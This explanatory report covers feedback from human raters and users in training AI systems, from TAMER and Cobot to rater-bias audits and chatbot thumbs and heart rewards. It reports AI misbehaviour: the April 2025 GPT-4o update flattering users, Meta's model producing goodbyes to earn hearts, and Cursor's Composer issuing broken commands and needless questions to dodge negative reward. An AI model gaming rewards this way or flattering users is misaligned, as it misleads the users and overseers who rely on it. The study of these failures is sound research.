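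If the person meant only one of these actions, at least 62.5 percent of the credit goes to the others. This does little lasting harm if different actions surround the mistake each time, because the misplaced blame is spread across many actions. But if the car always follows a certain mistake with the same correction, the correction is blamed almost every time too. A very late press is worse, because the mistake falls outside the window. If the person disapproves 0.9 seconds after a mistake began, all the blame goes to later actions, including any that corrected it.

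Nineteen people trained the car, and over 20 attempts their learners reached the goal in less total time, on average, than two versions of a standard algorithm that learned without human feedback. This shows that TAMER can work with rapid actions, but not how much dividing the credit helped or whether the window was the right one. Twelve years later, *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (2021) described the best choice of distribution as largely unexplored, with a uniform one still common. *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) lists a simpler option, pausing the learner after every step until the person has had time to respond. Pausing is easy in a simulation but impossible for a helicopter in flight.

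### When the press comes early

TAMER's window assumes that feedback always follows the action. The people who taught Sophie to bake a cake broke this assumption when they rewarded objects they wanted her to use next. People can also respond to an action they expect before it happens.

In Matarese and Sciutti (2020), *Towards Transparency of TD-RL Robotic Systems with a Human Teacher*, 23 people used a joystick to teach a humanoid robot to choose balls in a particular order. In one session, the robot only pointed at a ball, and people began giving feedback, on average, halfway through the movement. In the other, it looked at the ball before pointing, and people began giving feedback while it was still looking. TAMER would have credited the earliest of this feedback to whatever the robot had done before.

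The robot sometimes moved its hand about in mid-air before choosing, to appear uncertain. People gave negative feedback during this hesitation even when the robot went on to choose correctly, though this feedback was much weaker than before a wrong choice. The way the robot delayed its choice therefore also affected when people judged it. The researchers thought people had noticed that the robot needed help. A learner that treated this feedback as a judgment of the choice would count it against a correct choice.

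### What the moment of intervention reveals

When someone intervenes can also be useful evidence. Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, analysed 3,585 times that people physically redirected a robot arm as it tried to put blocks into matching holes. The 120 participants could take hold of the arm whenever they liked. The researchers trained a model to predict when a person would step in, given the robot's planned path and where the block should go.

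They then used the model in reverse. If every candidate goal *g* is equally likely at first, its probability after the person steps in at time *t* is

*P*(*g* | *t*, path) ∝ *P*(*t* | *g*, path)

Suppose the arm moves towards the red hole and then turns towards the blue one. If the person grabs it just as it turns, the red hole becomes the more likely goal, because someone who wanted the block in the blue hole would have no reason to intervene then.

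Timing improved the robot's estimate of the goal when combined with where the person first took hold of the arm and which way they began to push, as long as the corrections came during the first 90 percent of the planned path. With later corrections included, the combination did worse than position and direction alone. Timing also added nothing when the estimate already used the point where the person let go, since people usually released the arm very close to the goal.

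The model predicted interventions better when it used several features of the robot's movement, such as whether the robot was heading directly for the goal, than when it used only the efficiency of the path. In an earlier study by the same group, people stepped in sooner, sometimes unnecessarily, when a robot seemed more competent. An early correction may therefore reflect high expectations rather than a serious mistake.

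A button press has no position or direction, so its timing might be relatively more valuable to a learner. But Wang and colleagues' method depends on a model of when people intervene, built from thousands of examples where they already knew the goal. A designer who has not told evaluators what to judge would first have to find out what makes them press the button.

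## Raters of language model answers who choose their own criteria

Researchers have tried to infer what drives paid raters' judgements of language models from large collections of scores and choices. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked crowdworkers to score 900 answers from 1 (very bad) to 5 (very good) "based on whatever criteria you think are important". A different group recorded which of ten kinds of error, such as factual mistakes, repetition and refusing a reasonable request, appeared in each answer. The answers were news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, written by four language models or taken from human-written reference texts.

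The researchers then looked for the weights that best predicted an answer's overall score from its errors:

score = *a* − *w*₁*e*₁ − *w*₂*e*₂ − … − *w*₁₀*e*₁₀

Each *e* is 1 if the answer contains that error and 0 if it doesn't, and each *w* is the number of points the error takes off. The weights come from lasso regression, which sets a weight to zero unless it clearly improves the prediction. Six of the ten errors had nonzero weights. Refusals took off the most points, while factual mistakes and misstatements of the user's own material took off far fewer. The four errors with zero weight were also the rarest, so the data provide little evidence about how much raters would mind them.

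Raters may have given factual mistakes little weight because they didn't care about them or didn't notice them. The low weight could also come partly from the people who marked the errors, if they missed some or flagged answers that had none. Suppose one answer in five contains a factual mistake that lowers its score by a full point, and the markers flag one answer in 25. If every flag is right, the penalty estimated by ordinary regression is 0.83 points. If half the flags are wrong, the estimate falls to 0.31, even though the raters penalize mistakes just as much.

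Some of the flags were probably wrong. As an attention check, the researchers sometimes showed an answer written for a different prompt. The people marking errors rightly called these answers irrelevant but also reported more factual mistakes and self-contradictions in them, despite instructions to judge facts regardless of the prompt. They seem to have decided that an answer was bad and then found other faults in it, which psychologists call a halo effect.

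Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) report similar behaviour in *Plausibility as Failure*. Their evaluators had separate criteria to apply, but often confused correctness with relevance or consistency, and relied more on fluency and structure as the tasks became denser. The researchers changed both the tasks and the rating forms between rounds, so they cannot tell whether the tasks, the forms or fatigue caused this shift.

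### Confident wording

In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues gave the models hidden instructions to sound cautious or authoritative. Crowdworkers again checked the answers for errors, and the researchers carefully checked a sample themselves. The table shows how many answers, excluding refusals, each group thought contained a factual mistake.

| Style of answer | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
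|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Normal | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers thought the cautious answers were the least accurate, while the researchers found them the most accurate, perhaps because those answers were shorter and made fewer claims. The researchers' percentages are based on only about 50 to 60 answers in each style, so the difference between 12.5 and 24.6 percent could be chance. Chance is less likely to explain why the crowdworkers' shortfall grew from 5 percentage points for cautious answers to 22 for assertive ones. But the researchers had a hypothesis about tone and could see the tone of the answers they were checking.

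The crowdworkers were instructed to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google. They earned 60 pence per pair of answers and a median of more than £13 an hour, which implies that a typical worker spent less than three minutes on a pair. In that time they had to read two answers and check each for several kinds of error, and naming a criterion does not help much if the evaluator has no time to apply it.

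Overall quality scores also rose with assertiveness (a correlation of 0.68) and language complexity (0.53). Better answers may simply sound more confident, but answers written under the cautious instruction received the lowest quality scores, which suggests that tone had some effect. However, this instruction also made the models refuse more often, which may have lowered the scores too.

If raters reward confidence, training on their scores should make models sound more confident. Hosking and colleagues offer what they call preliminary evidence of this. At the same quality score, Meta's Llama 2, which was trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, sounded more assertive than Cohere's Command. But the two models differed in size, maker and training data, and Cohere had also fine-tuned Command on preference scores, so this was not a comparison of models with and without human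 feedback. Llama 2's answers could also be overly cautious. When asked how to make sloe gin, Llama 2 in its normal style warned that this might be illegal, while Command gave a recipe.

### What laboratories have told raters

Laboratories have often given raters instructions only a little more specific than "whatever criteria you think are important". Anthropic asked crowdworkers to choose the more helpful and honest of two answers, and told them that "lying isn't helpful". It did not expect them to check many facts, and they often preferred answers containing web links that didn't work. At one stage, about 20 people had produced about 80 percent of the data, so "helpful" largely meant whatever those people took it to mean. Anthropic selected crowdworkers for the quality of their writing, and their choices matched those of its researchers only about 63 percent of the time, compared with 50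 percent for guessing.

OpenAI screened its raters more closely, hiring about 40 contractors to help train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, after testing their judgement. Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) point out in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* that one of the four selection criteria was agreement with OpenAI's researchers. A company that selects raters this way can pass on its researchers' criteria without writing them down.

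OpenAI also instructed the contractors to reward answers that admitted uncertainty. The resulting model sometimes responded that a simple question had no single answer when it had a fairly clear one, and OpenAI's researchers suspected that this instruction partly caused the problem. Raters without such an instruction may reward too much confidence, but instructing them to correct for this can teach a model to hedge when it shouldn't.

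Other projects separate the criteria, as the HelpSteer3 guidelines do. Raters for PKU-SafeRLHF, a public safety dataset, recorded which of two answers was more helpful and which was safer. The dataset also includes an overall preference.

### Working out the criteria afterwards

Researchers can't change the instructions given for an existing dataset, but they can look for patterns in the choices. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) turns preference data into readable principles, which it presents as a way to detect unintended biases. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, report that their method found over one and a half times as many statistically significant preferences as Inverse Constitutional AI, including some unsafe ones that the earlier method missed.

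Movva and colleagues convert each answer in a pair into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then subtract one list from the other. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, learns to describe these differences with 32 features, of which about four are active for a typical pair. A language model then describes each feature in words, such as "uses emojis", based on pairs in which the feature is strong. The researchers discard any description that does not match the feature on new pairs. They then estimate how much each remaining feature changes an answer's chance of winning, after adjusting for the answers' lengths.

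They applied the method to seven datasets. The table shows some of the results for five of them, in percentage points.

| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena (public votes between chatbots) | Refuses the request | −31 |
| | Uses headings, lists and bold type | +19 |
| Community Alignment | Uses paragraphs instead of bullet points | −48 |
| | Emphasises sustainability | −34 |
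| HH-RLHF (Anthropic's crowdworkers) | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
| | Advises directly without a clarifying question | +7 |
| PRISM | Won't give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 |
| | Uses a neutral, formal tone | +9 |
| Reddit | Uses slang or informal language | +7 |

The HH-RLHF result on uncertainty is stronger evidence for Hosking's suspicion about confidence than the comparison of Llama 2 with Command. Movva and colleagues warn that a model trained on these choices may learn to avoid uncertainty altogether. They note that earlier research found that training on HH-RLHF increases overconfidence.

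These are correlations, and some are easy to misread. The raters who rejected answers about sustainability were mostly centrist or left-leaning, and probably did not object to sustainability itself. The prompts had little to do with sustainability, so the raters may have rejected the answers for being irrelevant. A reward model could still learn to penalize answers that discuss sustainability when it is relevant. The researchers removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics, so their results do not show how raters weigh style against correctness.

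The features predict choices reasonably well, achieving about two thirds of a trained reward model's improvement over guessing. In a sample of 5,000 choices that raters explained in writing, 60 percent of the explanations matched at least one of the pair's active features, compared with 33 percent for randomly picked inactive features.

Movva and colleagues found stronger evidence about refusals by changing the votes. A reward model trained on the original LMArena votes passed only 8.9 percent of a set of safety tests, where guessing would pass 25 percent. They then reversed the 1,000 votes in which the refusal feature was strongest and trained the model again. The retrained model passed 46.2 percent, and its other abilities did not measurably change. The first model had therefore learned to prefer unsafe answers because voters disliked refusals.

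### Twenty-one principles that raters never saw

Buyl and colleagues started with 21 principles from an earlier project, such as "be helpful" and "reject cruelty", and checked how often human choices in PKU-SafeRLHF and the part of HH-RLHF about harm followed them. For each pair of answers, they used OpenAI's GPT-4o to judge which one followed each principle better, if either did. They counted a consensus if at least one principle favoured an answer and none favoured the other.

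When there was a consensus among the principles about which answer was better, human raters chose the other answer in 28.9 percent of pairs in HH-RLHF and 14.4 percent in PKU-SafeRLHF. Random guesses would go against the consensus half the time, so if the HH-RLHF raters followed the principles whenever they weren't guessing, they must have guessed on about 58 percent of these pairs. They could also have consistently applied a criterion that was not on the list.

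Buyl and colleagues call these choices arbitrary, but the data do not establish this. The raters had never seen the 21 principles, a single principle could count as a consensus, and GPT-4o may have misjudged some pairs. The researchers acknowledge that even deciding whether an answer is cruel can require discretion.

Principles conflicted in 15 to 20 percent of pairs, and these cases show which principles the raters cared about most. No principle always won, but in HH-RLHF the raters most often sided with rejecting conspiracy theories, racism, sexism and cruelty, and least often with being helpful, being obedient and protecting free speech. This fits what Anthropic had asked for in that part of the dataset, so even a loose instruction seems to have shaped how they judged.

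Reward models also learned much of the raters' ranking of principles, though nobody had written it down. Buyl and colleagues trained two reward models on the HH-RLHF choices. One ordered 14 percent of the pairs of principles differently from the raters, and the other 21 percent. A random ranking would differ on about half.

### Why raters of the same answers disagree

These audits have mostly treated a dataset as if one person had made all the choices. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined individual judgements in two datasets. In MultiPref, four people compared each pair of answers. In HelpSteer2, three to five people scored each answer separately for helpfulness from 1 to 5, and the researchers inferred each person's preference from the difference between the two scores. Raters favoured opposite answers in 39 percent of the MultiPref pairs and 24 percent of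 the HelpSteer2 pairs, not counting pairs where everyone's preference was slight.

The researchers read 100 of these pairs from each dataset to draw up a list of ten causes of disagreement, then classified 50 new pairs from each by cause. They could assign several causes to one pair.

| Possible cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length or amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
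| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Mistakes in an answer | 14% | 24% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from raters' personal taste rather than errors. But they inferred the causes from the answers without asking the raters. Two answers nearly always differ in length, so length is an easy explanation to give. With only 50 pairs, each percentage could be off by more than ten points. The researchers also agreed only moderately with each other about the causes.

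Movva and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about format by following individual raters across many choices. In Community Alignment, bullet points were popular overall, but an estimated 18 percent of raters preferred paragraphs. No other feature divided the raters as much. Following individual raters gives better evidence of taste because it tests whether the same person keeps making the same kind of choice.

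*Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on disagreement, separates systematic variation, which a model can learn, from random variation, which it can't. One person's scores can contain both. In the PRISM data, Ghafouri and colleagues found someone who scored the same exchange, "Hello" followed by an offer of help, at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. These scores are hard to explain by any criterion. Another person scored the same neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and 54. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that the answer can seem either balanced or evasive, and that the score depended on how the person saw it at the time.

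Reward models can hide disagreement between raters. Zhang and colleagues trained one on the combined scores of HelpSteer2's raters. Its scores for the two answers differed by 1.57 points when raters agreed, and by 0.86 points when most of them saw a tie. When raters strongly preferred opposite answers, the difference was 1.34 points, closer to the figure for agreement than to the figure for a tie. A language model trained with this reward would learn to favour one side's preferred answer almost as strongly as if the raters had agreed.

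### One answer or two

Raters scored each answer separately in Hosking's study and HelpSteer2, and chose between answers in MultiPref, LMArena, HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF. None of these studies asked raters simply to approve or disapprove of a whole answer. Unlike a score, a choice between two answers doesn't reflect how raters judged the qualities both answers share.

Suppose the kitchen speaker sends two correct answers to a rater's screen. The rater values each at 6 points and adds 1 for a bulleted list, which only one of them has. A long wait lowers both scores by 2 points. If given an approval button, the rater presses "good" for any answer that scores above 5.5.

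| | Plain answer | Answer with list | Comparison | Approval button |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No wait | 6 | 7 | List wins | Both good |
| Long wait | 4 | 5 | List wins | Both bad |

Waiting for two answers affects whether a rater approves of each one, but not which one the rater prefers, provided the wait counts equally against both. This makes comparison the better method if the learner can't control its speed. When Anthropic's crowdworkers complained that some models were slow, the company raised their pay, and as long as both answers appeared together, the delay favored neither. An impatient rater might also start to prefer whichever answer is quicker to read.

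Comparison has a drawback too, because even a slight preference for lists makes the answer with the list win every time. With the approval button, the list makes no difference to the rating in this example, though it would if the cutoff were 6.5. A comparison also produces a winner when both answers are bad, unless the rater can reject both.

The criteria that a comparison can reveal therefore depend on which answers the designer offers. PRISM and Community Alignment gave raters the same instruction, to start conversations about values. PRISM drew its answers from 21 language models, and the answers differed mainly in tone, style and whether they engaged with the question. Community Alignment prompted one model to write four answers with diverse values, and these answers differed more in substance. Movva and colleagues accordingly found different criteria in the two datasets. If every pair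 had contained two refusals, comparisons could not have shown that raters dislike being refused, but approval ratings of single answers could have.

Hosking's raters scored each answer separately but saw two at a time, so a poor answer may have made the other look better, as happened with players in the video-game experiments. Unpaid users who click a thumb under a chatbot's answer usually see only one answer, so findings from comparisons may not apply to them.

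### What agreement can hide

Laboratories often report how much their raters agree. For InstructGPT, OpenAI's screened contractors agreed with each other 73 percent of the time. A second group, who had not taken the screening test, agreed 77 percent of the time, so there is no sign that screening made the judgements more reliable. Zhang and colleagues report a kappa of 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

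Judgements can be valid despite low values like these. If the designer wants to know what people like, a rater who always prefers short answers and one who always prefers long ones both give useful information. The standard public version of HelpSteer2 leaves out examples with high disagreement, which raises agreement in the remaining data but also removes many of the cases that would show raters using different criteria.

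High agreement can be just as misleading. In Hosking's first experiment, the crowdworkers who marked errors agreed reasonably well about factual mistakes, scoring 0.64 on a measure similar to kappa. In the second experiment, crowdworkers doing much the same task reported mistakes in 4.3 percent of normal answers, but the researchers found them in 20.3 percent.

Raters will often agree when most of them miss the same kind of mistake. Suppose a fifth of answers contain a factual mistake, and each rater independently misses four out of five of those mistakes and never raises a false alarm. Any two raters will then give the same verdict on about 94 percent of answers.

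## Feedback from users of deployed systems

People who use a deployed system can notice mistakes that paid raters miss, because they know what they meant to ask and can run the code or cook the recipe. But nobody pays them for feedback or tells them what to judge, and they usually don't give any.

### Cobot in the Living Room

*Cobot* (Isbell, Shelton and colleagues, 2001) describes how researchers let the residents of LambdaMOO, an online community, train a software agent in May 2000. LambdaMOO was a text-based virtual mansion where people typed commands to talk to, hug or comfort one another. The agent, also called Cobot, spent its time in the mansion's busy Living Room and already answered questions about who interacted with whom. The researchers then let it act unprompted. They wanted it to be useful, interesting and entertaining, which they called a "deliberately ambitious and underspecified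 goal".

Every few minutes, Cobot chose one of nine actions. It could stay silent, introduce two users, comment on the mood of the room, raise a topic in one of four ways or start a "roll call" in one of two ways. In a roll call, someone makes an announcement, such as that they are tired of a news story, and everyone who agrees joins in. Anyone could type "reward" or "punish" at any time. The software credited the command to the last action Cobot had chosen for itself and gave some of the credit to earlier ones. It also counted common gestures, such as hugging or spanking Cobot, as weaker rewards and punishments.

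Users could see everything Cobot did, but it did not tell them that their feedback could change only its unprompted actions, not its answers to questions. If someone hugged Cobot for a good answer, the learning system counted the hug as praise for Cobot's last unprompted action, perhaps a remark about sports. People had been hugging and spanking Cobot for its responses long before it could learn from this feedback, so some of them probably continued.

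Over five months, Cobot took 63,123 actions and received 3,171 rewards and punishments from 254 users, so about 95 percent of its actions received no feedback. Only 15 people gave feedback 50 times or more, while 218 gave it 20 times or fewer. One person, whom the researchers call User M, gave 19 percent of all the feedback. The researchers had expected a few enthusiasts to dominate, so they trained a separate learner for each user and mixed the learned preferences of whoever was in the room.

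For User M, Cobot learned to choose a roll call 99 percent of the time. For User S, who preferred comments on the mood of the room, it learned to make them 38 percent of the time, compared with 11 percent for a random choice. Its behaviour changed noticeably when either user came in. For most users, though, its choices stayed close to random, because those users had given little feedback or had shown no consistent preference.

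Some feedback that might look inconsistent depended on the situation. User O seemed to dislike roll calls especially when there had already been several. Cobot could learn this because its designers had given it a record of recent roll calls. Without that record, it could not have distinguished O's reaction to repeated roll calls from a change of mind.

The average reward fell over the five months, although the algorithm appeared to be working. Isbell and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that people in LambdaMOO valued novelty, so an action that amused them in May might annoy them by August. The other is that satisfied users stopped giving feedback, as M and S increasingly did once Cobot behaved as they wished. Rewards and punishments both became rarer, which suggests that users were not growing angrier, but users who had lost interest would also have given less feedback. A learner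 that treats silence as a reward of zero would gradually unlearn the behaviour that had satisfied people. Under the Kyoto robot's rule, ten silent turns would cut an action's score by 65 percent.

The researchers tested Cobot by comparing its choices with the feedback that had trained it. For User M, the two matched almost perfectly. This shows that the algorithm could learn a preference from feedback, but not that M enjoyed the result, let alone that others in the room did. *Cobot in LambdaMOO* (Isbell, Kearns and colleagues, 2006) reports that some residents complained that Cobot had made the Living Room noisier and changed how people behaved there. Anyone who left because of this would also have stopped giving feedback.

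### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in its chatbot ChatGPT, which then had 500 million weekly users. The updated model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update four days later. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

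OpenAI gave a fuller account on 2 May in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explaining that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update also included changes to ChatGPT's memory of its users and the use of fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial separately, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Thumbs ratings can favour agreeable answers, and OpenAI thought they had probably amplified the shift towards flattery. It had also seen memory make flattery worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect.

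An example with invented numbers shows how testing each change separately can miss such a problem. Suppose the main reward gives a candid answer 2 points more than a flattering one, and a new thumbs reward gives the flattering answer 1.5 points more. The candid answer still wins by 0.5. Suppose another change reduces the candid answer's lead under the main reward from 2 points to 1. Without the thumbs reward, the candid answer still wins. With both changes, the flattering answer wins by 0.5. OpenAI has not said how large its rewards were.

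Users' approval also helped the update pass its final tests. Before a release, OpenAI gives a small group of users the new model and looks at measures such as their thumbs ratings, their choices between answers and how much they use it. These users seemed to like the update. Some of the company's expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks included no test for flattery, and the company gave more weight to the users' response. If people rate agreeable answers too highly, a test based partly on their ratings is unlikely to reveal that training on those ratings has gone wrong.

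Someone who asks whether to leave a job can see immediately that an answer is supportive, but cannot yet see how the decision will turn out. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down given at that moment may therefore reflect how the answer felt more than how good the advice was. To address this, OpenAI proposed giving much more weight to long-term satisfaction. Thumbs data likely contributed to the flattery, but the evidence does not establish how much, because neither of OpenAI's accounts describes a test that removed only the thumbs reward.

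### Training a chatbot to earn hearts

Meta has published a more detailed record of training on users' approval. Users of its Meta AI chatbot can press and hold a message to give it a heart, which Meta calls a Love reaction. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, chose this signal partly because people who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to be using the chatbot a week or two later. Thumbs-up ratings were less strongly correlated with returning. Neither correlation shows that earning more of either kind of feedback would make people come back.

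The researchers assembled a million messages and labelled each one 1 if it had received a heart and 0 if it had not. Only about one message in 1,000 receives a heart, so they raised the proportion in the dataset to one in ten. They trained a reward model to predict the label from the message and up to ten turns of earlier conversation. The model scored a message with a heart higher than one without 85 percent of the time.

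Messages labelled 0 included ones that users liked without reacting to them and ones sent to users who did not know the heart existed, so the label did not necessarily mean dislike. Hearts tended to go to encouraging messages, pleasant endings and factual answers that users believed. The reward model was poor at telling true answers from false ones, and it sometimes penalised appropriate refusals. Filtering the training data barely reduced this problem.

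The binary format seems to have been less of an obstacle. In a side experiment, Han and colleagues took pairs of answers from Anthropic's helpfulness data, randomly kept one answer from each pair, and labelled it 1 if it had won and 0 if it had lost. A reward model trained on these labels was only about 3 percent less accurate at predicting preferences than one trained on the full comparisons. But every label in this test came from someone's judgement, while most labels in the heart data meant only that the user had not reacted.

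Meta trained three versions of a language model with the same rewards for helpfulness and safety but different weights on predicted hearts. It then randomly assigned users to the versions and collected at least a million prompts for each.

| | No heart reward | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts per million messages (approximate) | 1,000 | 1,097 | 1,280 |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |
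| Helpfulness score from a reward model | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Unsafe answers to prompts designed to provoke them | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |

The 28 percent gain in hearts is much larger than chance would explain. The 9.7 percent gain is less certain, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 1 to 19 percent. That range is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent even though one person can send many.

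Both versions trained on hearts became more cheerful and asked about half as many follow-up questions. The version with the highest weight sometimes ended conversations for no reason. It answered gibberish with a series of goodbyes, and in one example a high-scoring reply to a greeting said how nice it had been to chat. People often give a heart as they leave, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive one. The reward model had learned to associate goodbyes with hearts, and the language model produced goodbyes without the good conversation that normally comes first.

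The goodbyes cannot explain much of the gain, however. If they remained twice as likely to earn a heart, their increase from 0.72 to 2.8 percent would raise total hearts by only about 2 percent. The more cheerful tone more likely explains the rest, especially since hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. Some users may have preferred that tone. The live test measured hearts but did not include a survey on whether the new version served users better, so its results cannot distinguish a more pleasant chatbot from one that was better at prompting reactions.

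### The few who press a button

Ratings are also rare in workplace tools. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) followed 372 users of Cider Chat, an assistant for programmers, for nine weeks. They gave a thumbs up or down to about 200 of its 36,000 responses, or 0.6 percent. These ratings came from about 120 conversations, so at least two thirds of the users never rated a response.

Product designers often give users little reason to leave feedback. *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (2026), which tested feedback features with eBay users and staff, found that the features often didn't explain how feedback would benefit the user. A message such as "your feedback will help improve the model" mainly describes a benefit to the company. Asking for "helpful feedback" can also suggest that only some kinds are welcome. Such wording doesn't specify what users should judge, but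 it may still affect who responds.

Low response rates slow learning, and they can also bias it if the people who respond are atypical or respond more often to some kinds of answer than to others. Suppose a plain style of answer pleases 80 percent of users and a gushing style pleases 60 percent. One in 100 pleased users presses thumbs-up after a plain answer, but three in 100 do so after a gushing one. One in 100 displeased users presses thumbs-down after either. For every 10,000 answers, the plain style receives 80 thumbs up and 20 down, while the gushing style receives 180 up and 40 down. The gushing style has the higher approval rate, 82 percent against 80, and more than twice as many thumbs up, although it pleases fewer people.

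Selection also makes trends hard to interpret. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an AI classifier to search more than 500,000 rated conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude for ones that might distort people's beliefs or lead them to hand over moral judgements and personal decisions. The proportion of such conversations rose during 2025. The chatbot, its users or their reasons for giving feedback may have changed. For example, if a better model makes fewer ordinary mistakes, fewer people press thumbs-down for them, and worrying conversations make up a larger share of the rated ones even if they are no more common overall.

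In the same data, conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm received a higher proportion of thumbs up than rated conversations overall. The rate was also above average when there were signs that people had adopted false beliefs. It was well below average when there were signs that they had acted against their own values or made judgements that were not really theirs, and these conversations often contained expressions of regret. This pattern fits the idea that people mark down harm once they notice it, since someone who believes a false theory has no reason to complain about the chatbot that confirmed it.

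Sharma and colleagues could not tell how the same people would have rated a more careful answer. They also applied each rating to the whole conversation, so a person might have pressed thumbs-up for help with one thing while the classifier flagged another. The higher approval rates therefore do not prove that people prefer to be misled, but they are a reason to be wary of training on these ratings.

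### Learning from what users do next

A company can avoid relying on volunteers by treating all users' ordinary behaviour as feedback. Pang, Roller and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, tried this with 3.1 million messages from BlenderBot, a chatbot that Meta released to the public. They trained classifiers to predict how a person would respond to a message, then had BlenderBot write 20 candidate replies and chose the one with the highest predicted score.

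When the classifier predicted whether the person would reply at all, the share of controversial messages rose from 17 to 24.5 percent and the share of unfriendly ones from 9 to 12.5 percent. Provoking people can keep them talking. When it predicted a joyful reply of at least five words, controversial messages fell to 8.5 percent and unfriendly ones to 6 percent. Crowdworkers preferred this version to the original BlenderBot but saw no improvement in the version that maximised replies. The users were not trying to rate the chatbot, so the researchers had to decide which user behaviour to count as approval, and that decision determined whether the chatbot became friendlier or more provocative.

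Programming tools offer a signal closer to practical success. Cursor trains its coding model, Composer, on its users' behaviour. In a live test, the model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28 percent more often, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 percent. A programmer who keeps an edit has usually had a chance to run it, so a kept edit is better evidence of quality than a thumbs-up given on first reading. Latency also fell by 10.3 percent, so some of the decline in complaints could be due to faster responses.

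Even with this signal, the model could earn a better reward without doing better work. According to a summary on the programming site daily.dev, Composer learned to issue broken commands that avoided a negative reward, and to ask unnecessary questions to put off risky edits that users might reject. Meta's chatbot, by contrast, had asked fewer questions because hearts tend to come at the end of a conversation.

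### Corrections in users' own words

Users also tell a chatbot what is wrong with its answers without being asked. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, read a sample of conversations and found explicit feedback in about 30 percent of them, many times the rate at which Cider Chat's users clicked thumbs up or down. Users rephrased a request, pointed out a mistake, asked for missing information or, occasionally, thanked the chatbot. When the researchers searched a much larger collection automatically, they found about 15 negative comments for every positive one. They point out that users can get a better answer by correcting a chatbot but gain no practical benefit from thanking it.

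This imbalance makes silence ambiguous in a different way than it was for Cobot, since a chatbot user who changes the subject may be satisfied or may have given up. The automatic search was also imprecise, as only 58 of the 134 comments it identified matched the researchers' own reading. Models trained on answers that had drawn praise still beat their original versions in 69 to 81.5 percent of comparisons by a human judge, though the original versions were easy to beat because they had not been trained as chatbots.

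*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) found that users sometimes praise a chatbot for going along with an improper request, and that requests followed by praise were slightly more toxic than average. Training models to imitate praised answers and avoid criticised ones gave mixed results. One model's score on a set of long, difficult requests fell from 26.0 to 24.3 or 21.3, depending on which conversations the feedback came from, while another model improved.

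Liu and colleagues then tested whether users' complaints were useful for training. A stronger model rewrote the criticised answers, either with the user's complaint in view or from scratch, and the researchers trained smaller models on the rewritten answers. With one set of conversations, using the complaints raised a model's score on short questions from 6.38 to 6.86 but lowered its score on difficult requests from 28.0 to 23.4. The researchers suggest that the difficult requests were already clear, so a model trained to guess at unstated wishes may have followed them less closely.

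### Fixes that automated judges overlook

The results of such experiments depend on the judge that scores the answers, usually another AI model. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend argue that AI judges underestimate the value of feedback. They planted errors in good answers, for instance by changing a command to delete all accounts instead of only inactive ones. A large model and a small one then tried to improve each answer, with and without a comment explaining the fix. The researchers repeated the test with real user complaints.

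They also picked out the cases in which only the revision made with feedback had fixed the problem, and asked an AI judge which of the two revisions was better or whether they were tied.

| Test | Model | Fixed without feedback | Fixed with feedback | Judge preferred the fixed answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors | Large | 86.3% | 95.6% | 54.6% |
| | Small | 42.7% | 77.9% | 80.9% |
| Real complaints | Large | 70% | 89% | 34% |
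| | Small | 26% | 53% | 54% |

With feedback, both models fixed more problems in both tests, but the judge often failed to recognise the better answer. It was given the user's request and the two revisions but not the complaint, so it had to work out what was wrong, whereas a user who had tried the command and lost the accounts would already know. The judge did worst on problems that the large model could not find without help, which suggests that AI models miss some of the same problems. It also tended to reward changes in style over corrections of substance.

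The figures for real complaints are less reliable than those for planted errors. Another AI model judged whether each revision had fixed the problem, and its verdicts agreed well with a human's for planted errors (a kappa of 0.81) but poorly for real complaints (0.24). Real complaints are also not always useful for training a shared model. An AI model classified 48 percent of them as applying to anyone who asked the same question, and the researchers kept only those. If someone asks for a pasta recipe and then explains that it should be vegan, the correction helps that person, but a shared model should not apply it to everyone.

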